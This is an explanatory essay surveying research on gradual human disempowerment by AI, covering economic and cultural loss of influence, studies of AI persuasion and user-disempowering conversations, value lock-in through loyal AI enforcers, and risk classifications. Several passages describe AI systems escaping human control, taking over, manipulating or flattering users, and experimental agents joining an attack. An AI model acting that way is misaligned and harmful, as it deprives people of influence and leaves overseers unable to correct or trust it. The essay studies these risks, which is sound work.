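Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be rich and comfortable but have a shrinking share of influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

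Suppose people direct 90 units of spending in an economy of 100. AI then expands the economy to 2,000 units, of which people direct 200. They are more than twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 10%. This relative disempowerment could become absolute if AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy. If food became five times as expensive, people's 200 units would buy less than half as much food as their 90 units did before.

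| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are prosperous, but AI systems make most decisions about investment and production | People can't afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the edges of a culture that AI mostly makes | People can't understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems write and carry out most policy | The state regards its citizens as a threat, and they can't resist it |

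People may disagree about whether relative disempowerment is bad. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a town that lets AI run its buses has lost little if residents still decide where the buses go and can replace the system. Sienicki and Sienicki propose scoring human influence from 0 to 1, but add that any score depends on judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

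### AI as maker, selector and audience of culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They treat it as something that evolves. Ideas and practices compete, and the ones that spread best survive. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, while others exploit human weaknesses.

Until now, all ideas have needed people to hold them and pass them on. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members must be celibate, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and have since dwindled to a handful. A doctrine that killed all its followers would usually disappear with them. This dependence on people has given humanity limited protection against the most destructive ideas, since many harmful ones have still lasted for centuries.

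AI could weaken that protection by taking over roles that people have always filled. It already makes songs, pictures, stories and essays. Even when its work isn't as good as that of the best human artists, it is cheap and can be tailored to one person's taste. Human artists might then find it hard to earn a living or reach an audience.

AI also selects culture. Recommendation algorithms already influence which videos and articles people see, and an assistant that chose and summarised someone's news would have even more influence. People could write every song and still have little say over which ones are heard. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) treats this loss of influence over selection as separate from the loss of human authorship.

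The least familiar possibility is that AI becomes an audience for culture. Video makers already choose titles to suit recommendation algorithms. If most people got their news through AI assistants, journalists would have a reason to write for the assistants. Ideas that AI systems could easily interpret and repeat would gain an advantage, whether or not they were good for people. Eventually, AI systems might exchange ideas mainly with one another, and a doctrine could keep circulating among them after it had no human followers.

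AI is also becoming a conversation partner. People form many of their values by talking to friends, teachers and opponents, and Sahoo regards AI replacing them in these conversations as the most serious change. Kulveit and colleagues explain that people might welcome it because companies can design AI companions that seem to have unlimited patience and affection, which few friends have.

The best-known early example of an idea spreading through AI is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations online and journalists wrote about them, so text about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. Sahoo presents this as a small-scale case of AI taking over cultural evolution. But people did much of the spreading,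 and developers noticed the pattern and adjusted their products to suppress it.

The speed of change may matter as much as its direction. Societies took years to learn to distrust spam email, and are still adapting to social media. AI could generate and test new forms of propaganda or addictive entertainment much faster, which would leave people less time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies".

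They illustrate relative cultural disempowerment with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped many of these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet their cultures have little influence within the states around them. The example fits the possible result better than the way AI might lead to it, because settlers and governments took these peoples' land and suppressed their languages, whereas in the AI scenario people would mostly choose the new culture themselves.

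### Small disruptions and a threshold

Unlike both kinds of risk described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), gradual disempowerment doesn't require a single disaster. *Decisive* risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In *accumulative* risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

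An invented example shows how small disruptions could add up. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, and the society survives any shock smaller than its current resilience. Disruptions remove 5 points a year and repairs restore 3, so its resilience after *t* years is

100 − (5 − 3) × t

The society would survive a shock of 60 today, but after 20 years its resilience would have fallen to 60, and the same shock would bring it down. If repairs restored 5 points a year, resilience would never fall. Kasirzadeh expects the capacity for repair to shrink as the damage mounts, which would speed up the decline. She doesn't estimate the threshold, and she recommends simulations to study how the disruptions interact.

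Her main scenario takes place in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake news and images have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everybody, and criminals break into household devices. Attackers then use AI to black out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

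One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are much more connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that disruption spreads, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. Accumulated weakness would make a catastrophe more likely. It might also make recovery less likely, because people who distrust one another would find it harder to rebuild together, though survivors might still manage it.

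### What people hand over in conversations with AI

Researchers can't experiment on a whole civilisation, but they can study how AI affects individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of them worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

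The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower a user by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their moral judgements, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". An AI that confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would count as a severe case of reality distortion.

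Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Still, at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases each day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

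These figures mostly measure potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or later does. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, since people who regret taking an AI's advice may not go back and tell it.

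When people checked a sample, more than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of theirs on a four-level scale, which is a fairly loose test.

Two other findings bear on whether people would object. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They may have enjoyed harmful flattery, or had good reasons for wanting someone else to decide.

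The study provides little evidence about whole cultures, partly because of how it defines disempowerment. Someone can understand the world accurately, judge it by their own values and act accordingly, yet have no influence over the economy or the state. A society of such people would have none of the disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues measured, but it could still be disempowered in Kulveit and colleagues' sense. A slight push in the same direction in every conversation could also change a culture without producing a single severe case.

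Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between individuals and institutions, in which teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before AI competes with people directly. For example, a newspaper's journalists might let AI draft their editorials and barely change them. If the newspaper publishes faster and attracts more readers as a result, its rivals may copy it, and published opinion could drift away from what any journalist believes. The conversations don't show whether this is happening.

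### AI against expert persuaders

An AI that changes people's opinions on purpose could have a larger effect than one that only agrees with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the experiments on political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included four world champions in debating, who had prepared in advance and could win a £1,000 bonus.

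| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at telling when their partner said something false.

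AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

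The experiments are strong evidence that AI can win an argument with a willing stranger, but much weaker evidence that it could remake a culture. The researchers paid participants for their attention, whereas most people can ignore a political message. Friends and relatives may also be harder to out-argue than strangers, because people trust them. Nobody yet knows whether the small effects that last would add up over hundreds of conversations.

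The effect on a culture would also depend on who controlled the AI. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive systems, their efforts might largely cancel out. But a few companies supply the most capable models, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could sway public debate by choosing which positions their models argue for. In that case, the public would lose influence to the people who run these companies, at least at first.

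### Whether people would notice and resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that both gradual accounts underestimate society. His main criticism is that they rely on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

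Countries sometimes give up a technology that their neighbours keep. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although France kept its own. AI would be harder to refuse if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, it gave rivals an advantage in almost every industry and in war. Some institutions face less competition than others, however, and a school or court can keep human staff for years without being forced to close.

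Jedlička also objects that feedback in both accounts always increases the danger. This is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider regulation and redistribution but expect them to shift the burden elsewhere. But neither account explains when such efforts would succeed. In the example of declining resilience, if growing alarm led people to raise repairs from 3 points a year to 6, resilience would recover before the society reached the threshold.

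Jedlička next challenges the assumption that the public would stay passive. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines two decades later. Unions have already gone on strike over AI, and the workers it threatens now include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or independence because of it.

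The history gives some support to each side. The Luddites resisted, but the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and the machines spread. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when a strike of almost five months won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's power depends on their usefulness, strikes will become less effective as AI improves, and a government with automated security forces will have less reason to fear a revolt.

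Jedlička expects Europe's labour protections, China's party control and the lighter regulation of the United States to lead to different outcomes, so disempowerment might not be global. If even one large region kept people in charge, others could learn from it. But a government can restrain AI without giving its citizens more influence. For example, tight control by the Chinese Communist Party might prevent AI from running the country while leaving most people with little say.

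Psychology could also lead people either to resist losing influence to AI or to accept it. *Reactance* theory holds that people who feel somebody is taking away a freedom become motivated to regain it. But people also grow attached to machines. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots in their homes, though the robots couldn't speak. A person who loves an AI companion may see restrictions on it as the threat to their freedom.

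The most original idea in the critique is the "social singularity", Jedlička's term for an upheaval that people's *expectations* of advanced AI cause before the technology arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, fear of disempowerment could set off protests and laws that prevent it. Resistance would have its best chance at this stage, because employers and governments would still need people. But Jedlička accepts that governments might crush such a movement and become stronger, and that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before any revolt.

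Sahoo's June 2026 paper, which predates the critique, offers the best reply to the idea that people would notice their loss of influence. People can tell when they lose their jobs or when their votes stop mattering. But culture shapes what they want, so they may experience a cultural change as a change of mind and feel no loss to resist. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds, more speculatively, that institutions which treat human judgement as slow and expensive will delegate more of it, so people will also gradually lose the skill of challenging decisions.

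Sahoo's reply works better for slow changes than for fast ones. When a culture changes within one lifetime, older people remember how things were, and religious and other minorities may keep different values. Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025, after voters and politicians had noticed that the technology was changing childhood. But the ban came 19 years after Facebook opened to the general public, and AI may change culture faster.

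The reply can also become impossible to test, because if protest is taken as proof that people have noticed a problem and contentment as proof that the culture has captured them, no evidence could count against the theory. To avoid this, Sahoo proposes measuring human influence directly, with an index that combines how much of the widely consumed culture people make, how much of the selection they do, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. With equal weights and scores of 60%, 20%, 70% and 50%, the index would be 50%.

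Regulators would have to review AI's cultural role if any of the four scores fell too far within a year, and citizens' assemblies would help set the limits before AI had changed what people wanted. An average like this can't show whether a change is good or bad. People might have good reasons for preferring AI's music, and limits chosen in 2026 could impose one generation's tastes on the next.

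## When a change of values could become permanent

Every generation tries to pass its values on to the next, and so far each has partly failed. Roman crowds enjoyed watching gladiators kill one another, medieval bishops condemned lending at interest, and European gentlemen fought duels over insults well into the nineteenth century. Few of their descendants agree with them. *Drift* is this unplanned, continuing change in values. *Lock-in* occurs when drift stops because a regime or a set of values has become so stable that it is very unlikely ever to change.

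Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their work, could make values change faster and with less human say in their direction, or it could fix them permanently.

### Why drift usually leaves a way back

Suppose a society adopts a cruel practice, and each later generation has a 10% chance of giving it up. The chance that the practice survives *n* generations is

0.9^n

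If each generation has a 10% chance of ending a harmful practice, the chance that the practice survives is 35% after ten generations and about 0.5% after fifty. As long as the chance of reform stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the practice will almost certainly end, though a great many people may suffer first. Values that drift won't necessarily return to anything better, and some losses are final, such as a language that nobody recorded before its last speaker died. But each generation can usually change what it inherited.

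A bad change would become permanent only if something pushed the chance of reform towards zero and kept it there. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that AI could do this. It also points out that drift can lead to lock-in, because a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody ever leaves will eventually enter one.

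They say a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if an extremely well-informed observer would have been truly uncertain about it before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Ord had defined lock-in as a condition in which key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change, which leaves unclear who would find it impossible. A dictator may be able to repeal his own laws at any time, but if he never will, they are as permanent as if he couldn't.

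William MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for the same reason. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he looks for events that could easily have gone otherwise and that predictably affect how good the future is for much of civilisation's lifetime. Such effects can last even if society keeps changing. For example, if the United States or China gained unchallengeable power, its government might change a great deal over the centuries, but which country had won could still matter enormously.

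Finnveden and colleagues focus on institutions that keep the same goals for millions of years or more. They mainly assess whether such institutions would be feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

### Storing values exactly

Nobody can enforce a set of values forever unless it survives in detail. Writing preserves words, but later readers have to guess how the words apply to cases the writers never imagined. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An AI system, or a working digital copy of a human brain if engineers ever make one, could preserve the judgement behind the words, so people could start it up a thousand years later and ask how the words apply to a new case.

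Computer memory decays, but error correction can repair it. Suppose each copy of a single bit of data has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, and a machine always restores the version that most copies share. The chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Keeping copies on several continents would also protect them against fires and earthquakes. These figures hold only if errors strike each copy independently, which is a reasonable assumption for worn-out hardware but not for sabotage.

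People can preserve data exactly and still come to interpret it differently. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and the wording has not changed. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that those words forbid executing people for crimes they committed as children, which was legal when the ban was written.

Finnveden and colleagues would deal with this by putting every hard question to a fresh copy of the original mind. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the Constitution. But Madison would need a long briefing before he could rule on facial recognition, and whoever wrote the briefing would influence his ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies differently and having them debate the question. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could refuse to consider the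 question, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophical and technological progress to prevent new questions.

A civilisation that stopped inventing as a last resort might never leave the Earth before the ageing sun made it uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues also narrow the claim by accepting that careful moral thinking might eventually lead every institution to similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to do such thinking could be locked into different ones.

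### Loyal enforcement

Governments today depend on soldiers, officials and engineers who have their own aims and may disobey, resign or rebel. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could do without them. It would train an AI to understand a constitution, make enforcing it the AI's goal, and give the AI authority over the police and armed forces. It would also store copies of the AI in several places and regularly reload the original to check that the working versions had not changed.

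Nobody yet knows how to give a highly capable AI goals that reliably stay as its designers intended. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A regime without rivals could use slow and expensive safety methods, and it might accept an AI that shared most of its aims, since it would otherwise have to trust an endless series of human heirs. It could also reset its systems to a tested state, have them supervise one another and take a majority vote among copies.

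Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step than of the others, with good reason. A vote among copies of the same model removes random errors, but the copies can share the same flaw. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A regime that made loyalty its first priority would be more careful, but it would have to stay careful for millions of years.

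If the regime's AI enforcers stopped obeying it, the people under it might not benefit. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems with their own goals would probably rule instead. People would still have no influence, even though the founders' values would be gone.

### Rulers who never die

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last longer. These regimes try to remake human behaviour and so control almost every part of life. There are few cases to learn from, because the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one event.

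Military defeat ended Nazi rule after less than thirteen years, and Caplan sees no sign that Hitler faced serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors made the changes. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and killed far fewer people, Deng Xiaoping returned farming largely to private hands, and Mikhail Gorbachev began reforms but lost control of them.

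Caplan points out that communist rule was most secure while millions were starving, and that the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. He therefore rejects the common explanation that these systems didn't work. He thinks the new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them. If he is right, the main threat to a totalitarian regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the ruling party.

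This makes better surveillance of the public less important than it seems. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out of the party, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive. AI would also make succession unnecessary, because software doesn't age. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

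Caplan's argument concerns unusually secure rulers like Stalin and Mao, so it isn't weakened much by the objection that most dictators don't last long enough for old age to matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only about four years longer if people stopped ageing. But that average includes many weak rulers, so it is a poor guide to how much longer the secure ones would last.

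Finnveden and colleagues note that the copies in the Politburo of Stalins might fight, because copies of a human mind would each look after their own interests and Stalin distrusted potential rivals. The researchers therefore expect newly designed AI to be more stable than copied people.

MacAskill accepts that an immortal dictator could reflect on his values and change his mind, or give up power. He thinks such a change is less likely than in a free society, because moral progress often depends on people having to answer criticism, which a dictator can avoid.

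### A world without rivals

Caplan argues that new leaders also moderated their regimes because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, so doubt spread among them. A regime could close its borders, as communist Albania did, but it would then miss foreign inventions and fall behind its enemies.

A single world government would escape this dilemma. Its elites would have no foreign country to compare it with, and so no direct evidence that life could be better. It could also stagnate without losing a war. Caplan thinks that a few totalitarian blocs, like those in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than past regimes, because every neighbour would be equally miserable.

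A permanent totalitarian regime would be hard to establish. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change. Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper, *What is a Singleton?*, that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subdue the others. Caplan replied that modern communications made it very implausible that the first country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this.

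The strength of that reply depends on the speed of progress. Suppose two countries' AI industries both double in capability every year, and one is three months ahead. The leader is then about 19% stronger. If both began to double every month, the same three-month lead would make the leader eight times as strong. MacAskill expects growth to keep accelerating, in which case a small lead could become decisive. If progress stayed gradual, or if the leader needed chips and materials from other countries, Caplan would probably be right.

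Lock-in might not require a single winner. In an earlier definition quoted in *What is lock-in*, Riedel assumed a single decision-making body at the top of the world order. MacAskill thinks that two rival powers could sign a treaty and build AI police and armies loyal to it. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that every power kept what it had forever. Defenders have had that advantage before, with castle walls for example, but lost it to new weapons. MacAskill replies that inventions, including new weapons, will eventually run out, though nobody knows whether or when that will happen.

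Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits these figures are guesses, but the differences between them show how much his argument depends on foreign rivals. He also warns that people who call for world government to prevent other disasters might bring about this one.

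### Starting small

A government could become permanent by extending its power a little at a time, even if its leaders never planned that far ahead. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want an institution that they could never alter, but leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to make themselves secure for the next twenty, and then for the forty after that. MacAskill calls the point where this process becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity".

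Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in its first 10 years, a 5% chance in the next 20 and a 2.5% chance in the next 40, with the risk halving each time the period doubles. Its chance of never losing power is about 81%. If the risk instead stayed at 10% in every period, its chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, would be only 35%, and would keep falling towards zero after that. A regime that starts with ordinary security can therefore have a good chance of lasting forever, but only if its risks keep shrinking fast enough.

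Rulers would have motives to take the early steps toward making their values permanent. Advanced AI could speed up wars, inventions and political upheavals so much that a government might want extra stability just to last through its leaders' lifetimes. People with decent aims might want that stability too. MacAskill notes that anyone who fears fascism has a reason to ensure fascists can never take over, and a fascist would reason the same way about democracy.

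The evidence for permanent lock-in is still a chain of arguments about technology that does not exist. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Yet in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but its claims about long time scales cannot be tested. Its most convincing claim is a modest one, that the things that ended past regimes, such as death, mutiny and foreign armies, are not guaranteed to end future ones.

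### Losing the wish to go back

A dictatorship needs guards because its subjects might want a different government. MacAskill thinks that a dictatorship with advanced AI could do without much of its surveillance by creating subjects who approved of its rule. Most of the population might be AI systems, whose designers would choose their preferences, and governments or parents might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too.

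People might also make their own values permanent. MacAskill's examples include a believer who chooses to become incapable of doubting his religion, and a party member who proves her loyalty by making it impossible to change sides. Some preferences would last because the people who have them also want to keep them. Someone who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to keep wanting it, will refuse any treatment that would free him from that desire.

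Unlike the subjects in "Secret lock-in", who are held against their will, people here could leave but don't want to. An invented example shows how this might happen while every means of recovery still worked.

Suppose a country lets AI run its government and raise its children. The law allows any 5% of voters to call a referendum, and a simple majority would return both jobs to people. The country keeps trained human officials on standby and tests the handover every year. At the start, 60% of adults would vote to take the work back, but they see no hurry. Of the adults raised by AI, 2% would vote that way. Each decade, one sixth of the original electorate dies and is replaced by the same number of AI-raised adults.

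| Years since the change | Voters AI did not raise | Voters who would take the work back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 83% | 50% |
| 20 | 67% | 41% |
| 40 | 33% | 21% |
| 60 | 0% | 2% |

For about ten years, a referendum to restore human government would have succeeded. By the sixtieth year, too few people support human government to call one, even though nobody has repealed the law, dismissed the officials or rigged a vote, and last year's test of the handover went perfectly.

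The chance of recovery here is roughly

chance that people try × chance that the attempt works

Suppose that in year 60, the people of a contented country have a 1% chance of ever trying to recover and a 95% chance of succeeding if they try. Their chance of recovery is a little under 1%. A country occupied by a brutal and nearly invincible army might have the same chance if its people were 95% likely to revolt and 1% likely to win. Better-trained officials would barely improve the contented country's chance, because the main obstacle is that its people are unlikely to try.

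The example depends on the figure being 2% and staying there. If 15% of each new generation rejected their upbringing, they could keep calling referendums, and the question would stay open even though they lost. History suggests that some people would reject it. Soviet schools taught communism for about seventy years, but when hardliners attempted a coup to save the system in August 1991, the coup collapsed in three days. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that most of AI's effect on people's opinions had faded within months. Neither case closely matches an AI that raised someone from birth and could adapt to every sign of doubt, and nobody knows how well that would work.

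### By whose standard is it a loss?

The voters in year 60 would be content and would say they had lost nothing. An outsider who called this a catastrophe would have to explain why his opinion should count for more than theirs.

The abolition of slavery shows how difficult this is. In 1837 John C. Calhoun, a slave-owning US senator, told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good", and many planters predicted that abolition would ruin their whole way of life. Abolition did end that way of life, but hardly anyone now wants it back, and almost everyone regards abolition as one of the greatest moral improvements in history. As in the invented country, a powerful older generation considered the change ruinous and later generations had no wish to reverse it. Neither reaction proves that a change is a loss.

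*Present people's values* are the simplest standard. People alive now can say what they care about, and they have to make the decisions. But Calhoun could have used the same standard to defend slavery in 1837. The result also depends on whom one asks, because enslaved people were present too and would have given a different answer. Even if a poll fairly included everyone alive in 2026, most people could be as wrong about something as Calhoun was about slavery, and treating every departure from their values as a loss would protect that mistake.

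Another standard is *what people would endorse on reflection*, with better information and time to think. By this standard, abolition was no loss if slaveholders who honestly faced the facts would have changed their minds. But nobody can observe the result of ideal reflection, and some educated slaveholders thought about slavery for years and still defended it. People's conclusions may depend on their starting views. Finnveden and colleagues consider cases in which an AI's conclusion changes with the order in which it receives the arguments, and this can happen to people too. Voters whom AI had brought up to be content might also reflect carefully and remain content.

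A different approach is to judge a change by whether people can still revise their values afterwards, without deciding which values are right. Abolition does well by this standard, since millions of people gained a say in their own lives and their society could still change. A designed population does badly. But people can keep the legal right to revise their values after it has stopped having any practical effect, as happened with the referendum law. A useful test would have to include whether people meet real disagreement and know how others live, and that brings back arguments about what a good upbringing is.

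Keeping every option open would also be a mistake. Most people want the ban on slavery to be permanent, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from taking over permanently. They favour institutions that resist every change except those made through a few approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection, though somebody would still have to choose those routes.

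The ability to revise is the most useful of these standards for judging permanence, because a society that can correct itself has a way to recover from its mistakes. But this standard doesn't measure whether a change is drastic or harmful. A population might permanently lose interest in duelling, for example, and nobody would be worse off. Judging how drastic or harmful a change is requires a view about what matters, and that view might be mistaken.

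### Hanson's case against drift

In *Our Big Oops*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that cultural drift has itself become dangerous. If he is right, keeping values open to change would not protect them. He compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver corrects errors faster than bends and bumps create them. In his account, natural selection keeps cultures healthy. It requires many different cultures and some pressure that removes those that fail, and both have to keep up with the speed of change.

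Hanson writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and if one took up ruinous habits, its neighbours soon replaced it through war, famine or disease. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, whose elites have merged into a single world elite with much the same norms. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die, while admired activists keep pushing for change. Companies still copy good inventions quickly, but Hanson thinks shared norms, which no individual can easily change alone, may have been getting worse for more than a century.

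In a 2024 talk, Hanson supported this with a comparison from biology. According to a listener's outline, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he holds that selection between species matters more than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. A world with one culture would have almost no selection between cultures.

His main evidence is falling birth rates. If they continue, he expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, would then come to make up most of the world's population. The Amish have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, roughly 400,000 people would become about 13 billion after fifteen doublings, or three centuries.

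The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the Amish will still have as many children, and keep as many of them in the faith, when they outnumber everyone else and farmland is scarce. Falling birth rates also have other possible causes, such as contraception, education and the cost of housing, which could lower birth rates even in cultures that remained quite different from one another. Hanson's wider list of symptoms, which includes mental illness and excessive regulation, is even harder to trace to a lack of selection.

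The deeper objection is that a culture's ability to survive doesn't make it morally good. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies that survived many wars and famines. Hanson answers that people who want their descendants to achieve anything need those descendants to exist. That is a reason to care about survival, but it doesn't show that nothing else matters.

Hanson doesn't offer an easy cure. Splitting the world into small, isolated groups would restore variety but slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would be monstrous. Caplan also wants variety, with many independent governments that people can compare and leave if they are bad. Both would see danger in a single world culture under a single government, but Hanson fears that it would decay, while Caplan fears that it would last.

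The decline that Hanson predicts looks recoverable, at least in its early stages. He projects that the groups that inherited the world would grow rich, merge into a new world culture and start drifting again. Science and industry might lapse for centuries in the meantime. A physicist would probably consider that a terrible loss, though an Amish farmer living through it might not think anything needed to be recovered.

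## How research, company policies and laws class these risks

People with different values could argue for centuries about whether humanity had lost anything, but those who write lists of risks, safety policies or laws have to decide much sooner which dangers to include. Some sort dangers by their source, and others by how many people they might kill. Few sort them by whether humanity could recover, partly because that is so hard to know in advance.

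### Four research lists

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks by how they unfold. In a *bang*, a fairly sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life. In a *crunch*, people survive but can never develop much beyond their present abilities. In a *shriek*, some people or machines gain far greater abilities but achieve only a narrow and undesirable part of what was possible. In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation gradually evolves until little or nothing that we value remains.

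Bostrom lists deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and accidental grey goo among the bangs. Cultural change appears in the other three classes. He puts a misguided world government that stops progress among the crunches, a repressive global regime with advanced technology among the shrieks, and the slow erosion of core values among the whimpers. He has no entry for a digital attack. Since he lists only unrecoverable outcomes, he may have thought that people could repair their computers, or he may not have considered the question at a time when much less of the world depended on networks.

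*Classification of global catastrophic risks connected with artificial intelligence* (2020), by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, sorts catastrophes by the level AI has reached. They can happen before an AI starts to improve itself, while it is improving and escaping human control, or after it has taken over and begun pursuing its goals. At the earliest level, a computer virus with narrow AI skills could cause havoc. An AI trying to end its dependence on human industry might use nanotechnology, and one that had already taken over might do terrible damage through a flawed idea of what makes people happy. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single safety method would work at every level.

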